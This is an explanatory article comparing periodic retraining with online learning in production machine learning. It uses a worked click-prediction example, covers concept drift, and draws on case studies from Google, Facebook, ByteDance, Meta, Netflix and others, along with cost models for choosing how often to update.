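# Why production machine learning mostly retrains periodically instead of learning online

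## What separates periodic retraining from online learning?

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with known outcomes and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Serving is when the model answers users' requests. In periodic retraining, the weights stay fixed during serving, and at intervals a team trains a new version on accumulated data and swaps it in. In online learning, the weights change as each new example or small group of examples arrives. "Online" here refers to how the data arrive, not to the internet.

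*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) calls periodic retraining "the de facto industrial standard". *Online Learning* (Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, describes a similar default, in which practitioners train a model on a whole dataset at once, then deploy it with few or no updates. Both are researchers' descriptions of common practice rather than counts of deployed systems.

### A model that predicts clicks

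*On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) describes the model Google uses to predict how likely a user is to click on a search ad. For the query "yarn for sale", such a model might estimate a 15.3% chance of a click on one yarn shop's ad and a 10.4% chance on another's. An auction uses these estimates to set what advertisers pay, so their exact values matter as well as their order. Google's model has billions of weights and makes well over 100,000 predictions a second.

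A much smaller model shows the principle. Logistic regression, which *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) presents as the straightforward solution, takes a list x of features, each either 1 (present) or 0 (absent). Three might be present here: the query contains "yarn", the ad comes from the first shop, and the ad sits at the top of the page. Each feature has a weight. The model adds up the weights of the features that are present and squeezes the sum into a probability:

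ŷ = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

A sum of −1.71 gives 15.3%. Then the user clicks (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), and a loss function ℓ measures how badly the prediction missed: −log ŷ after a click, −log(1 − ŷ) otherwise. One step of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, then changes the weights:

w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; x, y)

The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights the other way. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. For logistic regression the gradient is (ŷ − y)x, so the update changes only the weights of features that are present, each by η times the error.

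With η = 0.1, a large value that keeps the arithmetic visible, a click gives an error of 0.153 − 1 = −0.847. Each of the three weights therefore rises by 0.0847, and the next prediction for the same ad and query rises to 18.9%. Without a click, each weight falls by 0.0153 and the prediction drops to 14.7%. If users click 15.3% of the time, the rare large rises and the common small falls cancel on average (0.153 × 0.0847 = 0.847 × 0.0153), so the weights stay roughly where they are. If the true rate drops to 10%, the falls outweigh the rises and the prediction moves down toward the new rate. The main appeal of online learning is that this happens without anyone having to notice the change or schedule anything.

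A neural network has many layers of weights, so computing the gradient takes far more work, but the update has the same form. Large systems also average the gradient over a batch of examples before each step. Anil and colleagues use batches of up to millions of examples.

### The same update on stored data and on a live stream

The formula does not specify where the pair (x, y) comes from. According to Bottou's *Online Learning and Stochastic Approximations*, the algorithm can draw examples at random from a training set or use events as they occur in the world. Bottou gives the example of an autopilot that keeps learning how its commands affect the aircraft's route, and so compensates for changes in the weather or the weight of the fuel. The idea is about as old as the field, and Bottou traces it through Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957 and Widrow and Hoff's adaline of 1960.

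On a stored dataset, a training program typically shuffles the examples and passes over them several times, as in the code in *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (2016). When training ends, the team saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that it can test, deploy or restore. On a stream, each example arrives once, in the order of events, and training has no natural end. The two modes can share nearly the same data pipeline. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system built at ByteDance in which one queue of examples supplies both. The online trainer reads the queue directly, and the batch trainer runs once enough examples have accumulated in storage.

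The measure of success differs between training on stored examples and learning online. *Global Convergence of Online Limited Memory BFGS* (2014), which fits a click model, evaluates training on stored examples by the loss after a given amount of computing time. When examples arrive online, it uses the loss after a given number of examples, because the aim is to adapt to changing preferences.

Online learning has two classic theoretical guarantees. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) argues that a learner that never sees the same example twice is reducing its expected error on new examples, which is the goal, and not just its error on a stored set. This argument assumes that examples are independent draws from one fixed source, which the paper acknowledges is not true of real streams. Hoi and colleagues give the other guarantee, which concerns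 regret. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single set of weights, picked in hindsight. For a good online algorithm, regret per example shrinks towards zero. This guarantee means less when the world is changing, because there may be no single set of weights that did well over the whole period.

### Concept drift

Click data do change. Anil and colleagues describe them as "highly non-stationary" and note that 15.3% is not a settled truth in the way that a correct translation is. Concept drift is a change over time in the data, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, that a model has learned. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, defines it as a change in the joint probability of inputs and outcomes, Pₜ(x, y) ≠ Pₜ₊₁(x, y), and splits that probability into two factors:

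P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) shifts when more people search for yarn in November. P(y | x) shifts when the same people, typing the same query and seeing the same ad, click less often because a rival shop has cut its prices. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) reports the view that a change in P(y | x) matters most, because a model must be updated to stay accurate through it. Some authors, including Dasari, use "concept drift" only for a change in P(y | x).

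Drift also differs in timing, and Dasari distinguishes abrupt drift (a fraud pattern that changes overnight), gradual drift (tastes that move over weeks) and recurring drift (weekdays against weekends). Ignoring any of these causes staleness, the accuracy or value lost by serving a model trained on older data. Google's *Production ML systems*, a course for engineers, gives the example of a model trained on July and August data to predict flower purchases. It works for several months and then fails badly around Valentine's Day.

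### From training once to learning from every example

Practice runs along a range, and the click model could sit anywhere on it.

| Practice | What happens to the click model | Where training starts |
|---|---|---|
| Train once | One version serves until somebody replaces it | Fresh weights, once |
| Retrain from scratch on a schedule | Every week, say, a new version trains on a window of recent clicks | Fresh weights each time |
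| Warm start on a schedule | Every night, say, the previous version trains further | The previous version's weights |
| Update every few minutes | One copy of the weights trains continuously and passes its changes to the serving copy every few minutes | The current weights |
| Update on every example | The serving weights move after each click or non-click | The current weights |

The methods in the first three rows produce a finished version that a team can inspect before it serves anyone. The last two are online learning, though in the fourth row the weights serving users are minutes behind the training copy. Other sources define online learning more loosely. Google's course, for example, applies "online training" to any model that trains "continuously or at least frequently", which could include a nightly retrain from scratch.

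The options in the lower rows are barely available for some models. Standard implementations of random forests and gradient boosting, two popular methods built from decision trees, do not support further training of an existing model, so their owners retrain from scratch (Raschka, 2024, *Stateless and Stateful Training*). Neural networks do support it, but the resulting model may be less accurate. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and then on all of it. It reached 51.7% accuracy on held-out images, while an identical network trained from scratch on the full set reached 56.2%, although both fitted their training data equally well. Logistic regression lost only about a point, which Ash and Adams did not consider significant damage. They also found that they could repair the networks with little computation by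 shrinking the old weights towards zero and adding a little random noise before each new round. The experiments used small image models without the usual training refinements, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a click model. But they show that continuing from old weights can give a worse model than starting again, even when the old data are still in the training set.

Discussions of "real-time" machine learning often confuse three separate choices: how often the weights change, whether training starts from scratch, and whether the system computes predictions on demand. The word "online" adds to the confusion because engineers also use "online inference" to mean making predictions when a request arrives. The alternative, as Google's course explains, is to compute predictions in advance and store them, which allows checks before anyone sees them but provides no answer for unusual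 requests. These choices can be combined freely, so a shop could retrain from scratch every month and still score each ad on demand, or continue training from the existing weights every night and store the next day's recommendations for all its customers.

### Fresh inputs with fixed weights

A model with fixed weights can still respond to something that happened a minute ago, because its inputs can change. Suppose the click model's inputs include the customer's last five purchases. A customer buys knitting needles at noon. By 12:01 the list has changed, and so has the prediction for the yarn ad. The weights haven't changed, since they already encode the general pattern that people who buy needles tend to click on yarn.

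Companies often keep such inputs in a feature store, a fast database of derived quantities that a model reads at request time. These inputs can also be out of date. Rajula (2026), in *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag*, shows that a stored input's age is at most L + W + d, where L is the delay before events reach the store's pipeline, W is the interval between recalculations and d is a scheduling delay. For one input in Rajula's simulation, L was 15 seconds and W was 10, so it could be 25 seconds out of date, plus the scheduling delay, while weights retrained weekly can be days out of date.

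Pinterest's recommendation system combines fresh inputs with periodic retraining. *TransAct* (Xia, Badani and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that reads each user's latest 100 actions at request time, while Pinterest retrains the weights from scratch twice a week. In a live experiment, users saved 11% more of the recommended items than users of a version without those real-time actions. But when the team stopped retraining, the advantage shrank over two weeks. Xia and colleagues conclude that real-time inputs make a model more sensitive to staleness, which can set in within days. Pinterest has still kept building on these inputs, and *TransAct V2* (2025) adds each user's lifelong history to the recent actions.

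Fresh inputs remove part of the need for online learning because they cover changes that show up in x. But if people who buy needles stop wanting yarn, the prediction will be wrong even with an up-to-date purchase list. Engineers can cover more changes by choosing inputs well. For example, if the inputs include the ad's own click rate over the past hour, even a frozen model can partly adjust its predictions when a rival's price cut reduces clicks. The flower model might have stayed accurate in February if its designers had trained it on a full year of data and included the date as an input. The weights themselves have to change when no available input captures a change.

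### If the rule is this simple

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a neural network trains only on new data and loses earlier abilities. A feedback loop occurs when a model's outputs shape the data it later trains on. A model that selects ads by predicting clicks is exposed to this because users can't click an ad it never selects. Teams guard against such problems with a release gate, the set of tests and approvals a new version must pass before it serves users.

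The simple update does very well where none of these matters. Dasari built a simulator that compared a frozen model with one that updated on every example, using the same data streams and several retraining schedules for each. When the model updated on every example, every schedule came within one percentage point of never retraining, on one synthetic dataset and two real ones. With the frozen model, accuracy after the drift varied by 15 to 55 points depending on the schedule. The conditions favored online learning, because the model was linear, the correct answer arrived straight after each prediction, predictions could not influence later data, and updates took effect without having to pass any test.

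Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, argues that the stop-and-start pattern of retraining "is a property of compute and process, not of learning itself". O'Reilly's *Continual Learning and Test in Production*, a chapter from an engineering textbook, calls continual learning "largely an infrastructural problem". These are practitioners' judgements, and the loss that Ash and Adams measured suggests that learning itself is partly responsible, at least in neural networks. Still, the update takes one line to write and engineers have known versions of it since the 1950s, so most of the reasons so many teams don't run it on their live models must have to do with something other than the update rule.

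## How do companies update deployed models, and where does online learning work?

In 2021 and 2022, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley interviewed 18 engineers for 45 to 75 minutes each about how they built, tested, deployed and monitored machine learning models. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) first reported the interviews, and a revised version, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), describes the participants in more detail. Six engineers worked at companies with fewer than 100 employees, six at mid-sized companies and six at companies with 1,000 or more. Their models were used in advertising, banking, cybersecurity, bioinformatics, self-driving cars and other areas.

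The engineers' retraining intervals ranged from an hour, for a recommender system, to a few months, for a website builder. Intervals also differed between models at the same company. The hourly figure is inexact, because the same engineer said that retraining took three to four hours and that each run started when the previous one finished. None of the 18 engineers reported a scientific procedure for choosing the interval, and one at a financial technology company described the choice as "finger to the wind".

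Convenience explains most of the retraining schedules. Many teams already ran a daily job to collect and clean new data, and they added retraining to it. A cybersecurity engineer said the team began retraining daily because a single batch job was simple and meant nobody had to worry about the model going stale. Engineers also preferred training a new model on fresh data to using more advanced techniques for handling drift. These accounts are some evidence that teams don't choose periodic retraining by comparing it with online learning.

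The study can't show how common periodic retraining is. Its eighteen participants are too few, twelve of them worked in the western United States, and the first were recruited through the researchers' professional networks. More importantly, Shankar and colleagues looked for people responsible for the "regular retraining" of a production model, so the recruitment criteria favored teams that retrain. They stopped recruiting when interviews no longer raised new themes, which is a sensible way to find out what practices exist but not how many companies follow each one. Dasari's summary of other industrial reports is similar. It describes pipelines that take hours to days and schedules that teams choose for predictability, but doesn't count how many companies work this way.

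Most production models are probably retrained periodically, but those models may not make most of the predictions. Google's search-ads model, which learns online, alone makes over 8 billion predictions a day.

### Google's search ads

Google's engineers described using online learning for their ad models in 2013, 2022 and 2025. The 2013 system used logistic regression, like the small click model above, but with billions of weights. McMahan, Holt and colleagues explain in *Ad Click Prediction* (2013) that a typical example has only hundreds of features present, so each update changes only hundreds of weights. The model trained on each example once, as data streamed in.

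The system didn't use one learning rate for every weight. Imagine estimating the bias of ten coins, one of which somebody flips far more often than the others. The estimate for that coin should soon settle down, while the estimates for the rarely flipped coins should still move a lot with each new result. McMahan and colleagues therefore gave each weight i its own learning rate:

ηᵢ = α / (β + √(sum of past squared gradients for weight i))

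The engineers tune the constants α and β. A common query word such as "yarn" has a small learning rate because it has a long history, while a shop that started advertising this morning has a large one. The change cut the model's ranking error by 11.2%, and the team considered a 1% reduction large. Ranking error here is 1 − AUC, where AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one.

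The other difficulty was memory, because half of all distinct features in some of Google's models occurred only once in billions of examples, and plain gradient descent almost never returns a weight to exactly zero. Google used FTRL-Proximal, a variant of the update rule that sets uninformative weights to zero, so that the copies of the model in its data centers could leave them out. A simpler rule, which ignored each feature until it had appeared a certain number of times, needed about three times as many nonzero weights for the same accuracy.

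Testing a model that never stops changing calls for a different method from the usual one, in which engineers hold back part of the data. Google uses progressive validation: the model predicts each example's outcome, the system records the loss, and only then does the model train on that example. If wₜ₋₁ denotes the weights after the first t − 1 examples, the score over T examples is

(1/T) × Σ ℓ(wₜ₋₁; xₜ, yₜ)

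If the yarn model predicts a 15.3% chance of a click and the user clicks, the recorded loss is −log 0.153, or 1.88. At the learning rate in the earlier example, the update then raises the prediction to 18.9%, which would give a loss of 1.67. Scoring after the update would therefore make the model look more accurate than it is. Scoring before the update lets a team use every example for both testing and training, which helps when it is looking for very small improvements. McMahan and colleagues totaled the results hourly and broke them down by country, query topic and page layout, because an average can hide worse predictions in one group. They call the score a good proxy for accuracy in service. The score would slightly overstate that accuracy if the copy serving users were older than the copy in training.

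By 2022 the model was a neural network, but Anil and colleagues still trained it in a single chronological pass and used progressive validation. They report that online learning performs best on ad data because the data change so much, though they base this on experience, not a measured comparison. They also found that older examples lose relevance, so they limit how far back the training data goes.

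*Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases of training at Google. Before learning from live data, a new model trains on many months of stored history, typically using 64 to 256 of Google's TPU chips for a couple of days. Once it has caught up with the present, it trains only on new data as they arrive, typically using one to four chips. The system divides this second phase into periods of, for example, an hour. At the end of each period, it pauses every component and saves a checkpoint. If a component fails, training restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats the data from the failed period.

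A team can save regular checkpoints of an online learner, so it can still go back to an earlier version. Google trains thousands of ad models a year. Each new design starts with a large batch run, although the weights of a finished design keep updating afterward.

### Facebook's trees and linear layer

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports how much staleness hurt the company's ad model. Engineers trained the model on one day of data and tested it on the following six days. They measured normalized entropy, the model's average loss divided by the loss from predicting the overall click rate every time. Lower is better, and a value of 1 means the model is no better than always predicting the overall rate. Moving from weekly to daily training reduced normalized entropy by about 1%.

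The model combined decision trees with logistic regression and beat either method alone by over 3%. Each tree sorts an ad impression through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an endpoint, and the endpoints become the input features of the logistic regression. The proposed design trained the trees in batches and the logistic regression online, so the trees' questions stayed fixed between batches while the regression weights kept changing.

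The 1% figure comes from comparing batch-trained models of different ages. It supports daily training over weekly training, but doesn't measure how much an online layer would add to a model already trained daily.

### ByteDance's Monolith

Monolith, ByteDance's recommendation system, also updates its parts at different speeds. Most of its weights are in embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a user, video, ad or other item. The rest, called dense weights, form the neural network that combines the embeddings into a prediction. A user's click changes the embeddings used to predict it, but every prediction relies on the dense weights.

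Monolith first trains on stored data, as Google's models do, and then switches to the live stream. Getting the new weights to the machines that serve users is difficult. Liu and colleagues write that their models usually take up several terabytes, too much to copy every few minutes, and must keep answering requests during an update. But only a small share of the embeddings changes in any short period, so Monolith records which ones training has updated since the last transfer and sends only those every few minutes. If 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers change in a minute, the transfer is about 400 megabytes.

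The dense weights are deployed once a day, at a low-traffic hour such as midnight, so fresh embeddings may run with a network that is a day old. Liu and colleagues saw no noticeable loss from this. They explain that the dense weights change much more slowly than the embeddings because they average over a very large number of examples.

To test how much frequent updates help, they used seven days of public ad-click data from Criteo. They trained on the first five days and simulated online learning on the other two, copying the latest weights to the serving model at three different intervals. The batch model appears to have stayed fixed after the first five days. The table gives AUC as a percentage, so random guessing would score 50.

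| Interval between updates | Online AUC | Batch AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 | 0.37 |

Updating every five hours achieved about two-thirds of the gain from updating every 30 minutes. Shortening the interval from five hours to one added 0.12 points of AUC, and shortening it to 30 minutes added only another 0.02. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be "as short as possible", but the gains in their results level off well before that. The simulation scored each block of data with the current weights, then trained on that block and copied the new weights across. The five-hour setting is therefore equivalent to a warm start every five hours, which a team could run as an ordinary scheduled job. Since the batch model seems never to have been retrained during the test, the experiment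 doesn't compare online learning with daily retraining.

ByteDance's live experiment on one production ad model produced much larger numbers. Online training improved AUC over batch training by between 14.0% and 18.1% on each of seven days. The paper doesn't give the starting AUC, how often the batch model was retrained, or what the percentages are relative to. If they are simple relative increases, an average gain of 16% would take an AUC of 79.4 to about 92, whereas the best gain in the simulation was 0.37 points. Perhaps the batch model was very stale, or the percentages use some other baseline. The result suggests that online training helped this model, but the size of the improvement can't be compared with other results.

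Monolith also tolerates losing some of what it has learned. It saves a snapshot of the training machines only once a day, so a machine that fails can lose a day of updates. Liu and colleagues assume 15 million daily users and 1,000 machines, each with a 0.01% chance of failing per day. One machine then fails about every ten days, and the system loses a day of feedback from 15,000 users. The researchers had expected to need frequent snapshots but found almost no loss of quality with daily ones.

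### Large recommenders in 2025 and 2026

Recent accounts from large companies describe update intervals ranging from seconds to weeks. Among the fastest is a system for Instagram Reels, Meta's feed of short videos. An early ranking stage scores about 1,000 candidate videos per request in under a tenth of a second. To save time, a part of the model called the item tower converts each video's features into an embedding in advance, and the ranking stage looks it up. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version, in production since late 2025, that sends new embeddings to the serving machines every 15 seconds. The typical age of an embedding fell from about five minutes to about 20 seconds.

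Although it runs on the machinery of gradient descent, this particular update copies a result and doesn't learn from an outcome. If M is the stored embedding and e is the item tower's latest output, the system treats M − e as the gradient and sets the learning rate to 1:

M ← M − 1 × (M − e) = e

The learning happens in the item tower, whose weights are trained separately on user behavior. Engagement with new videos rose by 5–6%, and among the newest videos, the system found more than twice as many of the relevant ones. These gains can't all be attributed to faster updates, because the redesign also gave a proper score to the 4% of videos that previously lacked one and removed differences between the embeddings used in training and in service.

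Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, updates one recommender's weights continuously from user activity and another's from each day's user logs. *TAGR* (2026) describes the first, which selects ads for live streams on a platform with more than 400 million daily users. It trains on small batches of user activity as they arrive, and Kuaishou periodically copies its weights to the serving machines. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes the second, which is built on a large language model. The language model is too slow and expensive to answer every request directly, so Kuaishou computes its suggestions slightly ahead of time, and a ranking model combines them with suggestions from a faster system.

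Netflix also updates its homepage model daily. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, a neural network similar to a language model that generates the whole page row by row. The version that Netflix first tested on users had about 200 million weights. Netflix periodically trains the model on a long stretch of history. Between those runs, it updates the model each day on the latest day's data, mixed with a sample of older data to prevent catastrophic forgetting. As at Pinterest, fresh inputs handle changes that happen in minutes. Netflix adds the user's latest actions to the model's input before generating the next few rows, so the model can respond within a single visit.

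Snap, the company behind Snapchat, has models that estimate how the effect of an intervention differs between users, and it updates them even less often. According to *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025), Snap continues training the existing models once a week on the most recently finished experiments. Continuous learning would make little sense here, since an experiment has to finish before its result can be used for training.

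*Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) proposes a system that updates a model at three speeds. Within each hour, serving machines use their idle time to train small adapters. Every hour, the central training system replaces the machines' weights with a full new set, because local changes would otherwise accumulate and make the model drift. Full retraining happens over days or weeks, when engineers make a fundamental change such as a new architecture.

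### What the online learners have in common

Their data drift fast. A new ad or live stream starts with no history, and a live stream may end before the next nightly training run. Liu and colleagues say the patterns in language and images barely change over centuries, while a user's interests can shift within a minute. That exaggerates the stability of language, but these patterns do change more slowly than users' interests. If a model's data change slowly, a recent checkpoint will do almost as well as a continuously updated one.

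Labels also arrive quickly and cost almost nothing. Every time a system shows an ad or a video, the user's response becomes a training example, usually within moments, although a purchase can come days later. Many of the engineers in the Berkeley study did not get labels this easily. One who worked in finance waited at least two weeks to learn whether predictions had been right. Another's company hired freelancers to label about 20 examples a day. A model can't learn from outcomes that nobody has recorded yet, so the supply of labels limited how often these teams could usefully update their models.

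A single wrong prediction does little harm in advertising or entertainment. If the yarn model predicts 18.9% instead of the correct 15.3%, an ad might appear in the wrong place or an advertiser might pay slightly the wrong price. The stakes are much higher for self-driving cars, and an engineer who worked on them told Shankar and colleagues, "We'd much rather gate deploying a model than deploy a model that's bad." Even in advertising, an error that affects every ad at once is expensive, however small each mistake is. An advertising manager in the same study described changes that needed approval from across the company because so much revenue depended on them.

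Finally, many of the weights in these systems are specific to one item or user. A click on a yarn ad changes the embeddings for that ad and that user, but not those for car insurance ads. This limits the damage from a misleading example and makes updates small enough to send every few minutes. The parts used in every prediction are often updated less frequently, as with Facebook's trees and Monolith's dense network. However, Google's 2022 model trains its shared layers in the same continuous pass as its embeddings, so such specific weights make online learning easier but aren't strictly necessary.

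## When does updating a model more often pay?

A model that learned from each observation immediately would have no old or new versions, as Katz points out, so nobody would have to decide when to retrain it. Teams face that decision because they collect data into batches and spend resources each time they turn a batch into a new version. How often they should retrain depends on how quickly the old version loses value.

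### The best interval between updates

Suppose each update costs c dollars, and the daily loss from staleness grows by a dollars for every day since the last update. Over an interval of T days, the loss climbs in a straight line from zero to aT, so it averages aT/2 a day. The cost of the update, spread over the same days, is c/T a day. The average daily cost is

C(T) = c/T + aT/2

A longer interval shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + a/2, equals zero:

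T* = √(2c/a), with a daily cost of √(2ac)

Suppose updating the yarn-ad model costs $2,000 and the daily loss from staleness grows by $40 each day between updates. The best interval is √(4,000/40) = 10 days, and the daily cost averages $200 for updates plus $200 for staleness, or $400. Updating every day would cost $2,000 for the update plus $20 for staleness, or $2,020 a day.

Moderate mistakes in choosing T add little cost. Updating every 5 days or every 20 days costs $500 a day, only 25% more than the minimum. This may be why teams that guess their interval still get acceptable results.

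Because of the square root, the best interval also shrinks more slowly than the cost of an update. If c falls a hundredfold, to $20, the best interval falls only tenfold, to one day. Updating every minute would be best only if each update cost about a thousandth of a cent.

Large companies have more reason to update often because a grows with the number of predictions, while much of c does not. If each day of delay added $4 million to a company's daily cost of staleness, and each update cost about a dollar, updating every minute would be the best choice. This helps explain why so many of the known online learning systems belong to very large advertising and video companies.

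Real losses from a stale model sometimes grow almost linearly over short periods, though they don't have to. In the simulation of ByteDance's Monolith, each hour cut from the update interval added 0.03 to 0.04 points of AUC, whether the starting interval was five hours or one.

### Computing costs and fixed costs

The cost c includes more than computing. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add the experts who deploy and maintain the model, collecting and cleaning data, and the risk of any new version. Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, lists validation, governance and disruption to users. Most of these costs don't depend on how much the weights have changed.

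If $500 of the $2,000 pays for computing and the other $1,500 is fixed, free computing would only shorten the best interval from 10 days to 8.7.

Online learning does save computing. A team that retrains from scratch every day on the latest 90 days of data processes each example in 90 separate runs, whereas an online learner typically processes it once. The learner's computing bill then depends on how much data arrives, not on how often the new weights reach users. If that bill is k dollars a day and each release has a fixed cost f, the average daily cost is

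C(T) = f/T + k + aT/2

The best interval is now √(2f/a), which doesn't depend on k. The table applies this to the yarn-ad model, with k at $20 a day for the online learner.

| Practice | Fixed cost per release | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch every 10 days | $1,500 | $400 |
| Learn online, release daily | $1,500 | $1,540 |
| Learn online, release every 8.7 days | $1,500 | $366 |
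| Learn online, release every minute | $0.10 | $164 |
| Learn online, release every 102 minutes | $0.10 | $23 |

When each release has a fixed cost of $1,500, the online learner's computing costs very little, but releasing its weights daily costs almost four times as much as the old schedule. The team's best option is to run the learner continuously and release a checkpoint every 8.7 days. Users can't distinguish this from periodic retraining. Online learning has a large advantage only when the fixed cost is close to zero, for example because automatic checks have replaced people. Even at ten cents a release, updating every minute is too often.

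Disruption is the hardest of the fixed costs to automate away. Retailers order stock based on sales forecasts, and a retrained model can change its forecast for a week they have already planned. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) measured these revisions for ten types of model on three public collections of business and sales data. For most models, forecasts were at least as stable when retraining was less frequent. Zanotti suggests retraining every 21 to 30 days for daily data and waiting up to eight weeks for weekly data. The experiments didn't measure what the revisions cost retailers, and they covered only full retraining. An online learner might revise its forecasts in many small steps, which could be easier or harder to plan around.

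### How fast data lose value

The other half of the rule, a, depends on how quickly old data stop being useful. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) measured this for Reddit text in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*. They trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 to predict the next word, using 100 megabytes of posts from one period, and tested it on posts from a later one. They then calculated how much text from the later period would have produced an equally good model. If 50 megabytes of new text did as well as 100 megabytes of old text, the old text had kept half its value.

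They fitted an exponential curve, e^(−μt), to the remaining value after t years. The half-life, ln 2/μ, varied enormously between topics.

| Reddit topic | Half-life in years | Value left after one year |
|---|---|---|
| History | Over 100 | Over 99% |
| Technology | 12.8 | 95% |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 | 92% |
| Politics | 4.6 | 86% |
| World news | 3.0 | 79% |
| Hockey | 2.8 | 78% |

After a week, 100 megabytes of text from across Reddit would be as useful for training as about 99.8 megabytes of new text. At that rate, retraining a general language model weekly would gain almost nothing. Accuracy falls even less than the data's value does, because halving the training text usually reduces a model's quality by much less than half.

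An average over all words can hide a change that matters. The name of a new prime minister is a tiny share of next week's text, but a user who asks for it will notice a wrong answer. The curve also smooths out the effects of individual events. Political text from October 2012 lost most of its value in 2015 and was least useful in February 2016, during the US presidential primaries. Valavi and colleagues suspect the political landscape had shifted drastically.

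They also conclude that a large archive protects an established company from newcomers when data age slowly. If data age quickly, a steady flow of new data is worth more than the archive, so a company gains more by attracting active users. Advertising is closer to the second case, and the companies with the most activity to learn from also make the most predictions that could be improved.

A model trained on old data doesn't always perform worse. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) defines staleness by the errors a model is likely to make on the questions users currently ask. If a shop's model has become wrong about winter coats, the error does little harm in July. Dasari found that 190 of 428 input features in a public dataset of card transactions had shifted measurably, yet accuracy did not fall consistently. Retraining just because the inputs had changed would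 have gained little.

Engineers can also make a model more tolerant of age. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes an ad system at the Russian company Yandex in which a large neural network summarizes each user's history in advance and a smaller network adds the latest events when a request arrives. Yandex needs about two days to process its logs and deliver new summaries, so during training the engineers hide the last two days of history from the large network. This teaches the combined model to work with summaries as old as the ones it will receive in service. Yandex refreshes a user's summary after an ad click and recomputes the summaries in bulk once a week, mainly for less active users. These refreshes change stored inputs rather than weights, but the reasoning about computation is the same, because Yandex refreshes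 most often the summaries that are most likely to have changed.

### When losses don't grow in a straight line

The loss from a stale model sometimes levels off. Suppose the yarn-ad model's daily loss grows by $40 a day as before but stops at $300. Never updating then costs $300 a day in the long run, and any schedule of regular updates costs more. In general, never updating is cheapest if the loss levels off below √(2ac), which is $400 here.

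Frequent retraining may add little accuracy in retail forecasting. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, trained ten types of model on daily sales from Walmart and weekly sales from online sellers, then followed them for a year. For most of the models, never retraining raised the error of single-number forecasts by less than 5%. On the weekly data, less frequent retraining improved accuracy. On the daily data, error rose somewhat more, by up to 5 or 6%, for forecasts of the range of likely sales, which retailers use to set safety stock.

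Moving from weekly to monthly retraining often cut computing time by 75%. For a retailer about the size of Walmart, Zanotti estimates an average computing cost of $750,000 with weekly retraining on daily data and $250,000 with none. But Zanotti doesn't estimate the cost of forecast errors. For a company that large, an error increase of even a few percent could cost more than the $500,000 saved by never retraining. Zanotti also notes that demand was stable in both datasets, so the results may not hold for a shop whose customers change their habits quickly.

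Sudden drift breaks the rule in a different way. Suppose the yarn-ad model loses nothing until a shock arrives, then loses $4,000 a day until the next update. Shocks come about once every 100 days. On average, a shock falls halfway through an interval, so the expected loss is

(1/100) × 4,000 × T/2 = 20T dollars a day

This equals aT/2 with a = $40, so the best schedule is still every ten days, at $400 a day. But about nine in ten of those updates fix nothing. A team that updated only after each shock would pay $2,000 every 100 days, or $20 a day, plus $40 a day for each day it took to notice the shock. If it needed two days, the total would be $100 a day, and it could have up to 15 false alarms every 100 days before the schedule became cheaper. If it needed more than nine and a half days, the schedule would be cheaper even without false alarms. The finance engineer in the Berkeley interviews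 who waited at least two weeks for outcomes would have had trouble making such a trigger work.

Deployment also takes time. If a new version always arrives d days after its training data end, the rule's average daily cost rises by ad, but the best interval stays the same. This no longer holds when an update takes longer than the interval between updates. In Dasari's simulator, a team can't start an update while another is in progress. With an update due every 500 steps and a delay of 520 steps, the system skipped every other update, so only about 10 of the 20 budgeted retrains took place.

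Large recommenders can run into the same limit. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* reports that more than 10% of the embeddings in one ByteDance system changed within ten minutes. Accuracy fell quickly between updates and recovered sharply after each one, so frequent updates were valuable. But sending 10% of a 200-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit network takes more than 26 minutes. Monolith's updates were much easier to send, at a few hundred megabytes a minute.

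### Should a team use a schedule or a trigger?

A trigger starts an update when some measurement suggests that the model has gone stale. Regol and colleagues show why the measurement alone isn't enough. They divide time into periods and define α as the cost of one retrain divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. The total cost is then

α × (number of retrains) + (sum of the error rates in each period)

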